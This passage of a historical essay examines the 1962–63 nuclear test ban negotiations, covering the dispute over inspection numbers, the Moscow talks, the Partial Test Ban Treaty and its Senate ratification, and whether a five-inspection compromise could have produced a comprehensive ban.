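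The Soviet accounts are less consistent. In December Khrushchev thought Dean had mentioned between two and four inspections. In February Kuznetsov said Dean had accepted exactly three. A Soviet contact named Zhukov attributed a similar figure to Wiesner. Several Americans may have made careless remarks, or one vague impression may have become more definite as Soviet officials repeated it.

The story about Wiesner comes from Cousins's December visit. Khrushchev told Cousins to go back to Zhukov, whom Cousins had seen two days before. Zhukov said Khrushchev was convinced three inspections and three automatic stations would fully satisfy the Americans. He claimed Wiesner had told him personally that two or three inspections would be enough. He also said the Soviet leaders felt they had been "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected the offer. Cousins reported this to Rusk, according to *Memorandum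 of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*.

The remark passed from Wiesner to Zhukov to Cousins to Rusk, who wrote it down. Zhukov was also delivering a warning that Soviet policy would change unless Khrushchev could show some results, and a story about broken American promises made that warning more effective.

The dates are a problem too. Cousins saw Khrushchev five days before the letter of 19 December, which Kennedy did not answer until 28 December. If Zhukov spoke to Cousins during the visit, he cannot have been complaining about Kennedy's reply. He may have meant Dean's refusal in November, or Cousins or Rusk may have mixed in something they learned later. The memorandum is therefore good evidence that Cousins brought a Soviet grievance to Washington, but poor evidence of what Wiesner said.

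Wiesner might well have said something of the kind. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), he said that the exact number "really didn't matter" and that most of his colleagues did not expect ever to carry out an inspection. With that view, he could easily have sounded relaxed about three in conversation. But he also called five a good compromise, which does not mean he thought two or three would be enough. He discussed the rival numbers without mentioning Zhukov or having dropped any hint himself.

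The order of events is another reason to doubt that an American invented the Soviet figure. Khrushchev's memorandum already contained the limit of two or three when Kuznetsov read it to Dean in November, before Dean explained what he meant by "small". By Dean's account, Kuznetsov was also the one who raised the figure in October. The Soviet Union had already offered three inspections in 1960. A hint from Dean or Wiesner is needed only to explain why Khrushchev expected the Americans to accept his figure.

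Dean admitted having said in October that the Americans would be reasonable, and his letter does not dispute Kuznetsov's reminder about the word "small". A Soviet official who wanted a treaty could have reported this to Moscow as a sign that the Americans were close to Khrushchev's number. This is a guess, and it does not explain why Moscow kept that impression after Dean named eight to ten inspections. Kuznetsov's report of the November meeting would be the best evidence on that point.

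There is stronger reason to think that Khrushchev did not invent the complaint as an excuse for Kennedy's refusal, because he had already cited Dean's supposed figure in the letter that made the offer. He could still have been using the figure as a bargaining tactic, to make his own number look like an American one, but that would have been an odd tactic to use on Kennedy, who could check the figure with Dean.

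### Cousins's second mission

By March American officials wanted Cousins to visit Khrushchev again. According to Wittner, Kennedy spent 80 minutes with Cousins on 12 March and telephoned him the day before he left. Cousins was to convince Khrushchev that the United States sincerely wanted a treaty, but he had no new number of inspections to offer.

Khrushchev received Cousins in April at his retreat in Gagra, on the Black Sea. Cousins described the conversation in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986). Khrushchev told him that the United States did not need inspections, because it could monitor explosions inside the Soviet Union from the country's borders, and that his advisers thought the Americans wanted inspections only to gather information. Khrushchev said he had still persuaded the Central Committee of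 the Communist Party to allow three, because he had heard that the United States wanted only that many, but that the Americans asked for six as soon as the committee agreed.

Cousins answered that there had been a misunderstanding and that Kennedy was acting in good faith. Khrushchev told him he sounded like a broken record. Cousins finally packed his briefcase and said he would have to go home and confess his failure to the president and to his own wife and daughters. Khrushchev asked him to sit down and agreed to start again.

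Wittner, who relies on Cousins's 1972 book *The Improbable Triumvirate*, gives a similar ending, in which Khrushchev accepted after six hours that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding" but said that "the next move" was up to Kennedy. Both versions come from Cousins, so they do not confirm each other. They also differ in places. In 1986, for example, Cousins remembered a conversation that ran well into a second day.

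He also recalled the American figure as six. Either he misremembered it or Khrushchev had given him the wrong number, since the United States had asked for eight to ten inspections and then seven. Foster had privately called six acceptable, but after 23 years the error is probably just a slip of memory, and it does not prove that Khrushchev knew Foster's view.

Khrushchev's statement that he had to persuade his colleagues also calls for caution. It reached Washington second-hand, through Cousins, and it was useful in negotiation because it implied that he could not go any higher. Wiesner said in 1986 that Khrushchev had told an American reporter, after the partial treaty, that he had not dared to go back to the Politburo again in case its members said Kennedy was playing him for a fool. This account is also second-hand, and Wiesner did not name the reporter. Both stories are consistent with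 Khrushchev having used up his influence with his colleagues on an offer that failed.

Cousins is not the only source for the grievance. In a private message of 11 April, Kennedy acknowledged that Khrushchev and his representatives had complained several times about a position they said the Americans had indicated the previous year. He denied that the government had ever adopted such a position and said all his senior representatives had assured him that they had never indicated one. But he said he respected Khrushchev's representatives too, and called the matter an "honest misunderstanding".

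This was a sensible approach because nobody had to admit to lying and Khrushchev did not have to accuse his own diplomats of a mistake. But it came more than three months after Kennedy's original refusal, and it did not change either side's number. When Cousins returned and described how the Americans had seemed to double their demand, Kennedy held his head and said he could understand exactly how Khrushchev felt, though Cousins is the only source for this reaction.

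### A quota over several years

On 16 March, Macmillan sent Kennedy a long letter urging a new approach and mentioning reports that Khrushchev had lost interest in a test ban. Macmillan felt a "very deep personal obligation" that he had to discharge "before it is too late", according to the Office of the Historian.

One option was to set the quota for several years instead of one, so that the inspecting side could carry out more inspections in a year with many suspicious events and fewer in a quiet one. Non-aligned delegates at Geneva had mentioned the idea, and American and Soviet scientists had discussed it.

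Pooling the inspections over several years would have been especially useful to the Americans, who wanted to keep some in reserve. If they always held back two, an annual quota of three would have left them only one inspection a year to use freely, or seven in seven years. With 21 inspections available at any time during those seven years, they could have used nineteen before touching the reserve. The Soviet Union would have admitted no more teams in total than Khrushchev had already offered.

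The plan also had disadvantages. Without a yearly limit, the Soviet Union might have had to admit many teams at once, which its officials would have disliked. And if the Americans used up their inspections early, they would have had none left for the last years of the period. A yearly maximum could have reduced both problems, but it would have made the plan somewhat less flexible.

Kennedy liked the idea but did not want to introduce it himself. In his *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, written in late March, he proposed to wait until the eight non-aligned countries submitted a plan, and then accept at least that part of it. If they had not submitted one by the Easter recess, he would consider bringing up the quota officially with the Soviet government. Waiting would have made it easier to present the change as a response to neutral opinion instead of another American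 retreat. But it also meant that Khrushchev had to wait several more weeks for Washington to act.

On 13 April Macmillan agreed to refer to the quota in a joint letter to Khrushchev, according to the notes to *Telegram From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan* (1963). The letter of 15 April mentioned it only as an idea from the neutral nations worth exploring, and did not give a total or a number of years. Kennedy and Macmillan wrote that the difference between three inspections and seven was real but "should not be impossible to resolve". They offered to send senior representatives to Moscow, and suggested that the three leaders could then meet to complete a treaty.

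The State Department wanted the American and British ambassadors to deliver the letter to Khrushchev personally within three days. If the subject came up, they were to tell him that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections. But when they asked Gromyko for an appointment on 17 April, he would not say where Khrushchev would be. He said it was high time to settle the matter and he hoped their governments were now ready to sign. They finally saw Khrushchev on 24 April.

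By then Khrushchev had publicly hinted that he might withdraw even the offer of two or three inspections. The day after the meeting, Reuters reported from Washington that the Western governments had proposed a total number of inspections to be spread over seven years, and that its sources believed the number was 30. The Press' *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963) carried the report and a State Department denial that anyone had discussed a specific number at the meeting. The joint letter contained no such figure, which supports the denial. The sources may have known of a proposal that officials were still considering, or may have been wrong.

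Thirty inspections over seven years, or about 4.3 a year, would have fallen between the 21 allowed by the Soviet offer and the 49 allowed by the American one. It would have given the Americans much of the freedom they wanted. Holding two in reserve, they could have used 28 over the whole period, not far below the 35 they could have used under an annual quota of seven with two held back each year. If officials really had a figure of 30 in mind, they would have done better to put it in the letter, which only invited Khrushchev to explore an idea. The number appeared in newspapers, but the State Department would not confirm it.

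Khrushchev's next message, the *Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, which his ambassador delivered on 29 April, did not address the quota. Khrushchev said he would answer the joint letter separately, but repeated that the Western governments were still far from having covered "their part of the distance" to an agreement. He was now asking Kennedy to match a Soviet concession, as Kennedy had asked him to match an American one in December. Neither leader had named a compromise figure he would accept.

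Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's suggestion to send a personal representative to Moscow and proposed 10 to 12 June for the visit. He sent a separate message on nuclear tests on 8 May. Kennedy acknowledged it and promised a separate reply, and he thought a visit by a personal representative would be more useful than ever. By the time Western negotiators met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July, he was no longer willing to discuss a quota of any kind. According to the Office of the Historian, he told them he would permit no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three.

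## Settling for a treaty that left out underground tests

The partial treaty of 1963 was a Western idea that the Soviet Union had been refusing for four years. The Soviet version added a moratorium on underground tests. When Khrushchev suggested in September 1962 that the moratorium last five years, Kennedy replied that agreeing on underground tests should not take that long, if the two sides were ever going to agree. He also said he could not justify sending the Senate a treaty on the other environments that would lapse if the underground talks failed. By 1962 neither government wanted inspectors for a partial ban, but they disagreed about whether underground tests should stop without verification while talks continued.

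The Western governments also presented the partial ban as second best. In *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy and Macmillan (1962) declared a "strong preference" for the comprehensive draft. Some American officials were less attached to it. James Goodby, who wrote most of the partial draft, recalled in an interview published by the diplomatic oral history archive ADST that early in 1962 he had decided a comprehensive ban was probably unattainable. That summer, according to Burr and Montford, McNamara told Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

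### Washington in June 1963

In a graduation speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for reducing Cold War tensions. He announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would soon meet in Moscow to seek a comprehensive ban. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

The United States gave up little in the short term by making the promise. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, from General Taylor's papers, explains that the Americans could not be ready for another atmospheric series until the summer of 1964 and expected the Soviet Union to begin one soon. But the speech was well received in Moscow. The Soviet government broadcast a full translation, according to the JFK Library, and Khrushchev later told the American negotiator that it was the best statement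 by any president since Roosevelt. Goodby thought that hearing an offer from the president himself reassured Khrushchev after the confusion over three inspections. Goodby's view is plausible, although he also said the promise had been his own idea.

Officials in Washington still expected little from the Moscow talks. At a meeting on 13 June, the Defense Department wanted to concentrate on an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow, raised the idea of a partial test ban. W. Averell Harriman, the under secretary of state who would lead the American delegation, called the test ban "merely a star on the stage of events." Others thought the main purpose of a partial ban was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and doubted it would help.

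Kennedy met his senior advisers on 21 June, and Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took notes. According to his *Office Diary* (Seaborg, 1963), the president had seen an article in the *Economist* and asked whether the British had changed their minds about needing on-site inspections. Foster said the best British scientists still thought them necessary. But McNamara admitted that the American government had no agreed paper on what the Soviet Union could accomplish by testing in secret. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said Penney had concluded that secret underground tests could not change the strategic balance. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department replied that this depended on what one meant by "strategic balance".

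Kennedy asked for a summary of what the Soviet Union could achieve in five to seven years of secret underground testing. By 1 July he had looked at a draft paper and wanted to know how quickly the Soviet Union could benefit from cheating. In a letter that day, reproduced in *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (Seaborg, 1989), the Defense Department suggested listing the separate lines of weapons research that might interest the Soviet Union, then estimating how many tests and how much time each would take.

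During the February argument about inspections, ACDA had not said how many tests a useful secret programme would need. Asking this before choosing seven inspections would have been more useful. The day after the letter, Khrushchev made the answer much less urgent.

### Khrushchev accepts a partial ban

In mid-June, Khrushchev hinted at a partial ban to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, who told the Americans. Khrushchev offered one publicly in East Berlin on 2 July. He said the Soviet Union had made this proposal before, and that the West had frustrated it by demanding "large-scale inspection of our territory." But the Western draft of August 1962 for a partial ban required no inspections. The important change was that Khrushchev no longer asked for a moratorium on underground tests. He now wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance,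 but his wording left it unclear whether he would insist on signing both agreements together.

Western officials thought Khrushchev's quarrel with China was the main reason. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow that July, attacking Soviet policy, and Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate on a highly emotional subject. According to Burr and Montford, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a Moscow reception that the treaty would be a way to call China to account when it held its first test.

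In the Senate debate, reproduced in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the tests of 1961 and 1962 had led Soviet scientists to think they had roughly caught up with the Americans in many critical areas. This would also help explain why Khrushchev could accept a ban in 1963 that he had refused in 1961.

Neither reason explains why Khrushchev preferred a partial ban to a comprehensive one. The simplest explanation is that a partial ban did not require inspections. In March he had told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer, and a partial ban allowed him to get a treaty without reopening the subject with his colleagues.

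### Taking the part or holding out for the whole

On 28 June, before the Berlin speech, American and British officials had agreed to try first for a comprehensive ban, without proposing a specific number of inspections at the start. If that failed, they would seek a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no restriction on underground tests. On 9 July, Kennedy and his advisers approved Harriman's instructions, which gave him wide discretion to conclude a partial treaty. When Taylor questioned its advantages, Kennedy told him the issue was settled.

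The best reason to hold out for a full ban was that Kennedy cared most about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and a partial ban would still let a country develop them by testing underground, though at greater expense. Macmillan had warned in March 1959 that permitting any tests would give new nuclear powers a loophole. A partial treaty might also weaken the demand for a full one, since much of that demand came from fear of fallout.

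A partial ban was achievable, and the West could monitor it. It would end most of the fallout and leave the United States free to test underground, as it feared the Soviet Union might do in secret under a comprehensive ban. The Joint Chiefs would also have opposed a comprehensive treaty when it went before the Senate. Some of Kennedy's advisers were unsure that a partial ban could slow the spread of nuclear weapons but thought it was worth trying.

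A few officials looked for a compromise between banning underground tests and leaving them out of the treaty. On 21 June Foster had suggested limiting their number and size, and Bundy pointed out that Hosmer, the Republican critic of the talks, liked the idea. Ormsby-Gore, now the British ambassador in Washington, doubted that the Soviet Union would accept it. A limit on the number of tests would also have left monitors with the old problem of distinguishing an extra test from an earthquake. A limit on size alone might have been easier to police from a distance, but it would have allowed any number of smaller tests.

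By July the partial ban was the better choice. Refusing it would have allowed atmospheric testing to continue, and Khrushchev had said nothing recently to suggest that he would respond by offering more inspections.

### The Moscow talks

Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the British science minister, met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on the afternoon of 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that near the beginning of the meeting Khrushchev ruled out inspections "in order not waste time". He would still accept black boxes, but he called inspection an outdated question and said there was no point in discussing numbers or procedures.

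Harriman answered that the president's scientists still considered inspection necessary. He and Hailsham had brought four scientists and suggested a meeting with Soviet experts, but Khrushchev said this would only be a polite exchange of views. When Harriman repeated that the Americans did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared them to a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev said it would take the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

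The negotiators said little more about inspections. Harriman saw no value in a long argument and agreed to discuss a partial ban as a first step. He had already handed over a letter from Kennedy indicating that such a ban posed no particular difficulties, so Khrushchev knew he could refuse inspections and still get a treaty. But the letter revealed little, because the Western draft of a partial ban had been public for almost a year.

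Khrushchev was willing to accept some foreign inspectors. At the same meeting he proposed posts at railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads to guard against surprise attack, and offered to admit Western inspectors to them if Soviet inspectors could work in the West. He excluded missile bases. He may have found inspectors at fixed, agreed places easier to accept than teams that could ask to visit the site of any tremor.

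The delegations spent the next ten days on the text. Khrushchev agreed not to make the treaty depend on France, which was absent. The Americans gave up a clause permitting nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because Khrushchev thought the world public would not understand it. On 17 July Harriman's delegation feared that the Soviets would delay the ban to get their non-aggression pact, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Gromyko settled for a promise that the three governments would consult their allies about the pact.

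The right to withdraw was harder to settle. The White House needed a withdrawal clause to satisfy the Senate and wanted to tie it to nuclear explosions, with Chinese tests in mind. Gromyko rejected that wording, possibly because it implied that Washington was pressing Moscow to restrain China. The negotiators agreed instead on "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty, and they initialled the text on 25 July.

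### What the treaty banned

The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) includes the full treaty, which has five articles. Each party must prohibit and prevent nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and must not take part in such explosions elsewhere. The treaty also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Any state may join. The treaty has no time limit, but a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

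The treaty does not provide for inspectors, control posts or an international control body. Outside instruments could detect most of the forbidden explosions, and other countries could check the rule on underground tests by looking for escaped debris, without entering the country that had tested. Explosions in outer space were harder to monitor, but inspectors on Soviet territory would not have solved that problem.

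The preamble commits the parties to keep negotiating for an end to all tests. It sets no deadline and requires no pause in underground testing.

### The price of ratification

The Joint Chiefs could still have prevented ratification by testifying against the treaty. On 16 July they had "reasonable doubt" that it would meet two of their conditions, according to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. By 12 August they supported it. In the State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they said that the Soviet Union probably led in very powerful weapons and that the treaty would prevent the United States from catching up. But they had not considered such weapons important in the past, and they hoped the treaty would further divide the Soviet Union from China.

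The Chiefs also judged that anything the Soviet Union could gain by cheating would be relatively minor. They had never been willing to say this about a comprehensive ban without a minimum size for prohibited tests. In return for their support they wanted four safeguards:

- an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
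- facilities ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly;
- better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser who had gone to Moscow with Harriman, later called this a "high price". Just keeping the country ready for atmospheric tests had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended the programme in 1993. The administration had also won military support for the treaty by promising to continue underground testing, which made it harder to reach a comprehensive ban that would end those tests.

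The safeguards may have surprised the Soviet government too. The August memorandum in Taylor's papers mentions a possible tacit understanding that the United States would limit its underground tests unless the Soviet Union overdid its own. According to one record, Thompson had already suggested this to the Soviets, but another mentions it only as something the Americans could suggest. The memorandum's writer thought Moscow must have regarded the safeguards as "a low blow". This is weak evidence of a broken promise. Kennedy told the Senate that his negotiators in Moscow had reached no other understanding, according to Time's *To Govern Is to Choose*, and the Soviet government publicly told its Chinese critics that it remained free to test underground.

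Opponents had lost much of their case because they no longer had inspections to argue about. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, Rusk told Kennedy that several senators felt let down because they had been fighting a comprehensive treaty. The physicist Edward Teller still testified against the partial treaty, but Fulbright said every other witness before his committee thought its advantages outweighed its risks.

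The Senate began its debate on 9 September. Kennedy agreed that day to give the party leaders a letter of reassurance, which senators took to mean that underground tests would continue and that the United States would stay ready to test in the atmosphere. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Kennedy ratified it in early October, and the government proclaimed it on 10 October.

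## Judging whether a compromise number could have produced a treaty

In the spring of 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive ban differed by four inspections a year. Wiesner later thought that five would have been a good compromise. But agreeing on a number would not have been enough to produce a treaty, because the two governments would still have had to settle how inspections would work, and two-thirds of the Senate would have had to vote to end American nuclear testing.

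### The case for five inspections

Burr and Montford write that Kennedy would consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides agreed on the arrangements, and that he had authorised Foster to settle at five during the January talks. This is hard to reconcile with Foster's conversation with McCone on 6 February, in which Foster's lowest figure was six. Kennedy may have given the authority privately, and Foster had little reason to mention it to McCone, who was sceptical of the whole plan. In mid-February the Joint Chiefs of Staff also understood that ACDA was ready to fall back to five or six.

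Khrushchev had accepted inspections in principle, and a compromise of five would have required him to admit only two more teams a year than he had offered. There was no strong technical case against five either. In the earlier example, the chance that five random inspections would select a test is about halfway between the chances for three and seven.

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Wiesner said he thought the exact number of inspections did not matter because their main purpose was domestic. If the United States had the right to inspect, opponents of the ban could not claim that the Soviets were testing and that nobody could prove otherwise.

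But if inspections were meant to reassure American critics, the number mattered a great deal, because those critics had heard the government ask for twenty. Kennedy believed that the Senate would never approve a treaty with only two or three after that request, and Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, agrees. Wiesner himself said that Kennedy would not move to five because senators had threatened to defeat the treaty.

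Kennedy may have overestimated that threat. Wiesner recalled that Kennedy toured the country after the partial treaty, intending to talk about the environment, and switched to the test ban when he saw how enthusiastic people were about it. He returned thinking that he would probably have fought harder for a comprehensive ban if he had known. But his audiences were applauding a treaty that dealt with fallout and let weapons development continue, and they had not heard the Joint Chiefs testify that a treaty would endanger the country.

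### Whether Moscow would have accepted five

There is no sign that anybody made the Soviet government a firm offer of five inspections. Goodby says that Foster and Ormsby-Gore hinted in January that they could accept fewer inspections than before, and that they tried to get better inspections in exchange for a smaller number. The Soviet delegates apparently had orders to discuss only the number, and only two or three. Their lack of interest suggests that five would not have produced a treaty, but less strongly than the rejection of a firm offer would have. They thought they had already agreed to the number the Americans wanted, so they had no reason to explore a higher one.

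Thompson, ambassador in Moscow until July 1962, made several forecasts of how far Khrushchev would go. During about five hours with Khrushchev on 25 July, he said that the Americans might give up permanent observation posts but would still need to verify suspicious events. Khrushchev dismissed this, saying that the United States could detect everything from outside the Soviet Union. Three days later Thompson cabled that Khrushchev would not accept more than one or two verifications a year "and probably none", according to the Office of the Historian.

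Khrushchev offered two or three inspections that December, so this forecast was slightly too pessimistic. In February 1963 Thompson told the White House meeting that the Soviets would never go above five, which did not rule out a deal at five. McCone's notes, published by the State Department, do not record Thompson's reasons. By 24 April Thompson was gloomier, writing to Rusk that Khrushchev was not going to move on the test ban and had probably agreed to further Soviet tests.

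Rusk had doubts too. A week earlier, he had asked the Committee of Principals whether there was any reason to believe that the Soviets really wanted a treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

In his July 1962 cable, Thompson wrote that Khrushchev resisted inspections partly because he was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably more because he wanted to conceal how weak the Soviet Union was. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs, as quoted by Burr and Montford, that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

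This explains Khrushchev's dislike of inspectors better than his limit of three, because the Americans already knew a good deal about Soviet weakness. Wiesner described how, soon after Kennedy took office, the Air Force and the CIA briefed him on evidence that the Soviet Union did not have the missile lead many Americans feared. McNamara then told the press. Khrushchev himself told Thompson that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were.

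Khrushchev did not think photographs revealed everything, though. His own staff had shown him some in which he could see airfields and factories but could not tell what the planes were for or what the factories made. Inspectors on the ground might have learned more, so he had good reason to want few visits and to keep them in earthquake regions, as he did in December. But if he could confine three teams to places where they would see little of military value, he could probably have done the same with five.

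American officials had also given Khrushchev reason to suspect that they wanted more than verification. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. On 11 March 1963, in testimony published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), Rusk told senators that inspections would have the added advantage of influencing the Soviet attitude toward secrecy. He meant that harmless inspections might make later agreements easier, but a suspicious reader in Moscow could have taken the remark differently. A few months earlier, the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had given the West important information about Soviet strategic forces.

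Soviet resistance to inspectors also began long before the quarrel over Dean's remarks. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe a Soviet proposal of May 1955 that included a test ban supervised by an international commission, but over the next year the Soviet government came to deny that a ban needed any special machinery. The 1955 proposal also offered fixed posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, nearly the same list that Khrushchev gave Harriman in July 1963. For eight years, then, Soviet leaders had been more willing to accept foreigners at agreed places than teams that could choose where to go.

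A compromise of five inspections would still have needed agreed terms, as the American offer of seven did. Burr and Montford are too certain that other problems would "no doubt" have prevented an agreement even if the two sides had compromised on the number. The Soviet delegation never gave its own terms, and the Americans had already made concessions on some of theirs. The rules on closed defence sites and disputed seismic evidence would have been harder to settle.

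### Opposition to a ban in Moscow

The evidence about Khrushchev's opponents at home comes mostly from outsiders. Goodby writes that Soviet scientists had urged Khrushchev to negotiate and that he made his December offer at some risk to his standing with the military and the Politburo. Cousins and Wiesner told second-hand stories about his trouble with his colleagues. Wiesner thought the Soviet Union had its own opponents of ending weapons development, but he admitted he did not know what threats Khrushchev had faced.

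There are reasons to think Khrushchev faced some opposition at home. The Soviet military had pressed him to end the testing moratorium in 1961. He was also weaker after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when he had to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba. Someone who spoke with him shortly afterwards told the American broadcaster WGBH that he was upset and understood that his political position had suffered. If he then persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept three inspections and Kennedy rejected that number, asking those colleagues for five would have been humiliating.

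Soviet leaders are less likely to have rejected inspections as an excuse to keep testing underground. Goodby notes that they thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing. A comprehensive ban would have removed that advantage, which the partial treaty preserved. The Soviet government had also offered several times to stop underground tests if no foreign inspectors came to check. It risked little by making that offer when it expected a refusal, but its choice of the partial treaty suggests that keeping inspectors out mattered more to it than stopping Western underground tests.

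### American opposition to ending tests

When his interviewer asked why there had been no comprehensive ban, Wiesner first said that it failed "because it meant stopping testing." In his view, people who only mildly disliked the partial treaty strongly opposed anything that would restrict the development of new weapons. Any citation of Wiesner for the claim that five inspections would have been enough needs to account for this answer.

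The Joint Chiefs' record supports him. According to Goodby, they backed the comprehensive treaty that Kennedy's negotiators took to Geneva in the spring of 1961. They were lukewarm about the August 1962 draft but did not object to it. By April 1963 they opposed any treaty "without a detection threshold under which the United States might legally test".

The number of inspections on offer fell during those two years, which could also explain why the Joint Chiefs of Staff turned against the treaty. But their own statement was about the magnitude 4.75 threshold. The 1961 treaty still had this threshold, while the 1962 draft banned all underground tests. The Chiefs' February memorandum ended with three main concerns: small tests would escape detection altogether, nobody had shown that the system had a reasonable chance of detecting evasion, and parties could not withdraw for three years. More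 inspections could have eased only the second concern.

In a memorandum to McNamara that April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) rejected the argument that a ban would preserve the American lead in nuclear technology. They wrote that the country could achieve or maintain superiority in all areas "only through an energetic test program in all environments" (quoted in Burr and Montford). On that view, even perfect inspection would not have made a comprehensive ban acceptable, because the United States would still have had to stop its own tests.

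McCone (1963) raised a similar objection on 2 July in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, arguing that an effective ban would preserve the Soviet lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons. A country could not have hidden a test of that size, so the number of inspections had no bearing on his objection.

The weapons laboratories had wanted an exemption for small tests before anyone thought of a quota. On 30 September 1958, a month before the Geneva talks began, Edward Teller of the Livermore laboratory asked the State Department for a treaty that allowed underground tests that were either below a certain size or undetectable by the monitoring system. He explained that Livermore was especially interested in developing small weapons. The laboratories were not unanimous, and Carson Mark of Los Alamos had disputed Teller's claim that a tester could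 muffle the seismic signal. But Goodby writes that the Atomic Energy Commission, influenced by its laboratories, had never liked a comprehensive ban.

The Commission also hoped to use nuclear explosives for construction. When Seaborg mentioned a new Panama canal in June 1963, Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff replied that the canal would take dozens or hundreds of explosions and would be "wholly inconsistent with a test ban treaty". The partial treaty allowed the Commission to continue underground experiments for this purpose. A comprehensive treaty could have allowed them only by making an exception for peaceful explosions, which a country might have used to disguise weapons tests.

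Kennedy's civilian advisers, by contrast, wanted the treaty, and their demand for inspections was sincere. McNamara told the president in July 1962 that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, and Rusk repeated the argument to the Senate committee in March. The advisers could overrule the Joint Chiefs within the administration, as Kennedy did on the partial ban, but they could not stop the Chiefs from telling the Senate what they thought.

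### Estimating the vote in the Senate

Rusk assured the committee on 11 March that any test ban would go to the Senate as a treaty, so it would need a two-thirds majority. Humphrey, who was chairing, warned him that some members would not agree with everything the administration said, and promised to call witnesses with every point of view. The Senate did not vote on a comprehensive ban that year, so the best starting point for estimating support is the September vote on the partial treaty, which received 14 votes more than it needed.

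If 15 of the 80 senators who voted for the Partial Test Ban Treaty had voted against it, the treaty would have failed by one vote. A comprehensive treaty would therefore have needed to keep the support of more than four-fifths of those senators.

Some of those senators had been hard to persuade. According to Time's *The Congress*, Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, had "grave doubts" about even the partial treaty before he decided to support it. Around the time of Kennedy's letter of reassurance, the Atomic Energy Commission set off two more underground explosions. Under a comprehensive ban, Kennedy could have kept the Joint Chiefs' other safeguards, but he could not have offered the underground tests that helped win them over.

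Some Democrats were also opposed. The Office of the Historian lists a letter of 25 July 1962 in which Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Chet Holifield told Kennedy of their concern about the American negotiating position. When they wrote, the government had not yet reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections, let alone five. Of the two, only Jackson, as a senator, could vote on a treaty.

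On 23 September the Senate rejected, by 76 votes to 16, a proposal by John Tower of Texas to delay the partial treaty until the parties added on-site inspections, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129* (1963). The partial treaty hardly needed inspections, so the 16 senators who voted for the proposal may have been using the issue to oppose a test ban for other reasons. The vote does not show that the other 76 senators would have accepted five inspections in a comprehensive treaty, where inspections were much more important.

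Some senators would have opposed a treaty whatever its terms. Papers Past's *Test Ban Treaty*, a news report from the summer of 1963, expected a hard core of about 20 senators to oppose the partial treaty, which they said would prevent the development of anti-missile rockets and other advanced weapons. Nineteen voted against it. If the same senators had opposed a comprehensive ban, which would have restricted weapons development much more, they would have needed only 15 more votes to defeat it.

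Foster was more confident. In June, *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact* (Meisler, 1963) reported his prediction that the Senate would approve any test ban treaty that the Soviet Union and the West signed. "It would be tough," Foster said, "but we could get a treaty through the Senate." He ran the agency that wanted the treaty and was speaking a month before the Moscow talks, so he had good reason to sound confident. But he had a point, because voting down an agreement that the president had already signed with Khrushchev would have been a more serious step for senators than criticising a negotiating position.

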